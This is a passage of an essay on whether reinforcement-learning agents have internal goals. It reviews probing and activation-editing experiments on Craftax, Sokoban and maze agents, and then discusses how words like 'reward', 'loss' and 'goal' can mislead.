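*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a network with about 5 million parameters trained to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. Probes on the network's activity accurately predicted which item the agent would gather or craft next. Probes given only the contents of the game screen did as well, because the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make the next sensible step obvious. The accuracy of the probes on the network therefore doesn't show that they had found the agent's current goal. When the researcher used what these probes had learned to push the network's activity towards a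 different goal, the agent didn't pursue it.

Changing an action isn't enough to support goal realism either, because an edit close to the output can force a move without changing the agent's goal. The edit should change where the agent is heading and leave it to use its own skills to get there. It should also work in places other than the one where the researchers found it.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

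The best evidence of this kind comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Researchers have trained networks to play it well by reinforcement learning without giving them any model of the game.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read from the network whether the player would later step onto each square, whether a box would leave it, and the direction of each move. Together these readings looked like plans, which improved when the network had extra time before its first move.

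The researchers then edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long route, where the network would normally take the short one. They changed the activity at squares on the short route to mean "never", and at the start of the long route to mean "go this way". They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. In 200 levels the two routes were for the player, and in another 200 they were for a box.

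| Layer edited | Player takes the long route | Box takes the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 80.6% |

Edits of similar size in random directions succeeded 28 to 34% of the time for the player and 4 to 32% for the box. The network filled in the rest of the new route itself. Bush and colleagues also give examples of the network planning sensibly in unfamiliar levels, including some with extra boxes and some where walls appeared or disappeared partway through.

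*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found the plans in a similar network without probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 store future paths. For example, high activity at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The network's weights extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path hits a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and erases its last few steps, so that another path can take over. Wiping the memory of the 59 channels at each step cut the network's success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

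Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to make the network choose a different next move, using 10,000 moves from ordinary play. Editing the channels for box paths worked 86.3% of the time, and editing those for the player's path 53.2%. Edits using probes worked 82.5% and 20.7% of the time, respectively. The researchers say the probes did worse because the probes relied partly on channels that were only correlated with the plan. Editing the channels that pass on the next move just before the network makes it worked best, at 99.7%, but this edit changes the move directly and so shows little about plans.

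The researchers' understanding of the mechanism carried over to a new setting. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level when they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks that they trained separately.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a system that has learned to pursue a goal by its own internal reasoning. The plans are certainly causes, but these edits changed only the route or the next move, not the boxes' destination. Trying to make the network push boxes onto another kind of square would test its goal.

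The network's preference for short routes does look like a summary of its behaviour, as a reductionist would expect. Training deducted 0.1 points for each step, but the path channels don't record a path's length. The network usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of a short path meet sooner, and the researchers were able to exploit this to make it take the longer of two routes. They found nothing in the network that represents "be quick".

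### Moving the target

Mini and colleagues came closer to editing a goal itself. In the maze network with eleven channels that track the cheese, they changed one of the layer's 32,768 activations so that one of these channels responded as if there were cheese at a chosen place. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese.

They measured the effect more carefully by copying the activity of all eleven channels from one maze into another. This changed the mouse's most likely move at a crucial junction in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the source maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place, so the channels also carry a little information about other things.

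The edit worked in many mazes, but not for every location in them. The mouse was harder to redirect to places far from its usual route to the top-right corner, and sometimes it ignored the edit, as it sometimes ignores cheese. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track it. This partly supports realism. The network has something like a slot for the cheese's location, but it also stores that location elsewhere, and the mouse's tendency to head for the corner also affects where it goes.

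*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studied agents that receive their goal as an input and head for places whose internal representation resembles the goal's. It gave every place in one of four rooms a representation opposite to the goal's, and the agent found another way to the goal that avoided the room. These experiments were preliminary and supplied the agent with a goal to compare places with, so they provide less evidence about whether ordinary training would create one.

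Experiments on the Craftax agent support the reductionists. After the attempt to edit its activity failed, the researcher trained copies of it on new rewards, such as points only for killing cows, and moved the weights that had changed most into the original. Moving 500 to 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new reward over 1,000 games. With two sets of weights at once, it usually pursued both goals. But each set served one particular goal, and there was no common place to insert a new goal. The researcher concluded that the agent had "goal-conditioned reflexes" rather than long-range reasoning that could serve any goal. The new weights came from training on the new reward, so their success doesn't show that the original agent already had a goal of killing cows.

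### What the words suggest

A researcher who names part of a network "goal" can easily find goals in it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott criticised this kind of naming in his 1976 memo *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. In a passage quoted in *Dreams of AI alignment*, he called names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL "a major source of simple-mindedness in AI programs". Ordinary programmers can safely name a routine after its purpose because they know how to achieve that purpose, but a researcher who doesn't yet know what understanding is may fool himself by calling his main loop UNDERSTAND. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could be persuaded that it understood something.

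The maze network passes a test like this. The name "channel 55" is about as uninformative as G0034, and editing that channel still steers the mouse. Mini and colleagues also call what they edited the network's "internal motivational API", which suggests much more than they found.

In *Dreams of AI alignment*, Alex Turner, one of the researchers on that project, extends the warning to standard machine learning vocabulary. "Reward" sounds like something the agent finds attractive. "Optimise" sounds as if someone is trying to achieve something, when it may only mean that a program repeatedly adjusts some weights. In a 2026 paper whose abstract appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026), LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni argue more broadly that terms like "agent" and "alignment" carry a narrow technical meaning and a suggestive everyday one at the same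 time.

Turner has also separated four uses of the word "loss", which the mouse with one parameter can illustrate:

- The loss can be a number that a computer works out during training, such as the 0.69 before the first update.
- It can be a mathematical function, here −log p, about which people prove theorems.
- People may say that a loss "represents" a goal, such as finding the cheese.
- They may say that an agent wants to minimise its loss.

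Turner would keep the first two and drop the third, because it leaves unclear what we should expect the trained system to do. The last can be useful but needs to be made specific, since an agent might want perfect predictions or a low number in the computer's memory. The update that raised w from 0 to 0.5 didn't give the mouse either desire. Someone who says that a purpose is "just a loss" usually means the number or the function, but a listener may think they mean what the system wants.

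Several people replied to Turner that critics should fault bad inferences, not words. One said that by "expectation" he means a weighted average, not a feeling of anticipation, and that he shouldn't have to prove this every time he uses the word. If a word has led someone to a wrong conclusion, a critic can spell out what the word means and show which step fails. Others noted that long replacement phrases are hard to think with, and suggested checking an argument against one concrete example. Turner answered that he hadn't concluded that people were confused from their vocabulary alone.

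The reply seems right, since a word does no harm to someone who draws no bad conclusion from it. But we often can't see the bad inference until we translate the sentence.

### One sentence in translation

The sentence "Training rewards the mouse for reaching the cheese, so it learns to want cheese" might be translated into mechanism as "Whenever a run reached the cheese, the training program recorded a 1 and then changed the weights to make the moves in that run more likely in similar situations."

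The translation doesn't suggest that the mouse receives a reward. The 1 goes to the training program, and the network may never have it as an input. The translation also doesn't imply that the mouse wants cheese, since the same training could have produced a mouse that seeks the corner.

We lose some useful things too. The original sentence is shorter and lets us quickly predict that the mouse will still reach the cheese from a new starting point, which is correct as long as the cheese stays in the corner. We also learn from it what the program is for. If a programmer types −1 instead of 1, the training program makes the successful moves less likely. We could describe that program step by step just as accurately without noticing anything wrong. We can recognise the minus sign as a mistake only if we know that the mouse was supposed to find the cheese.
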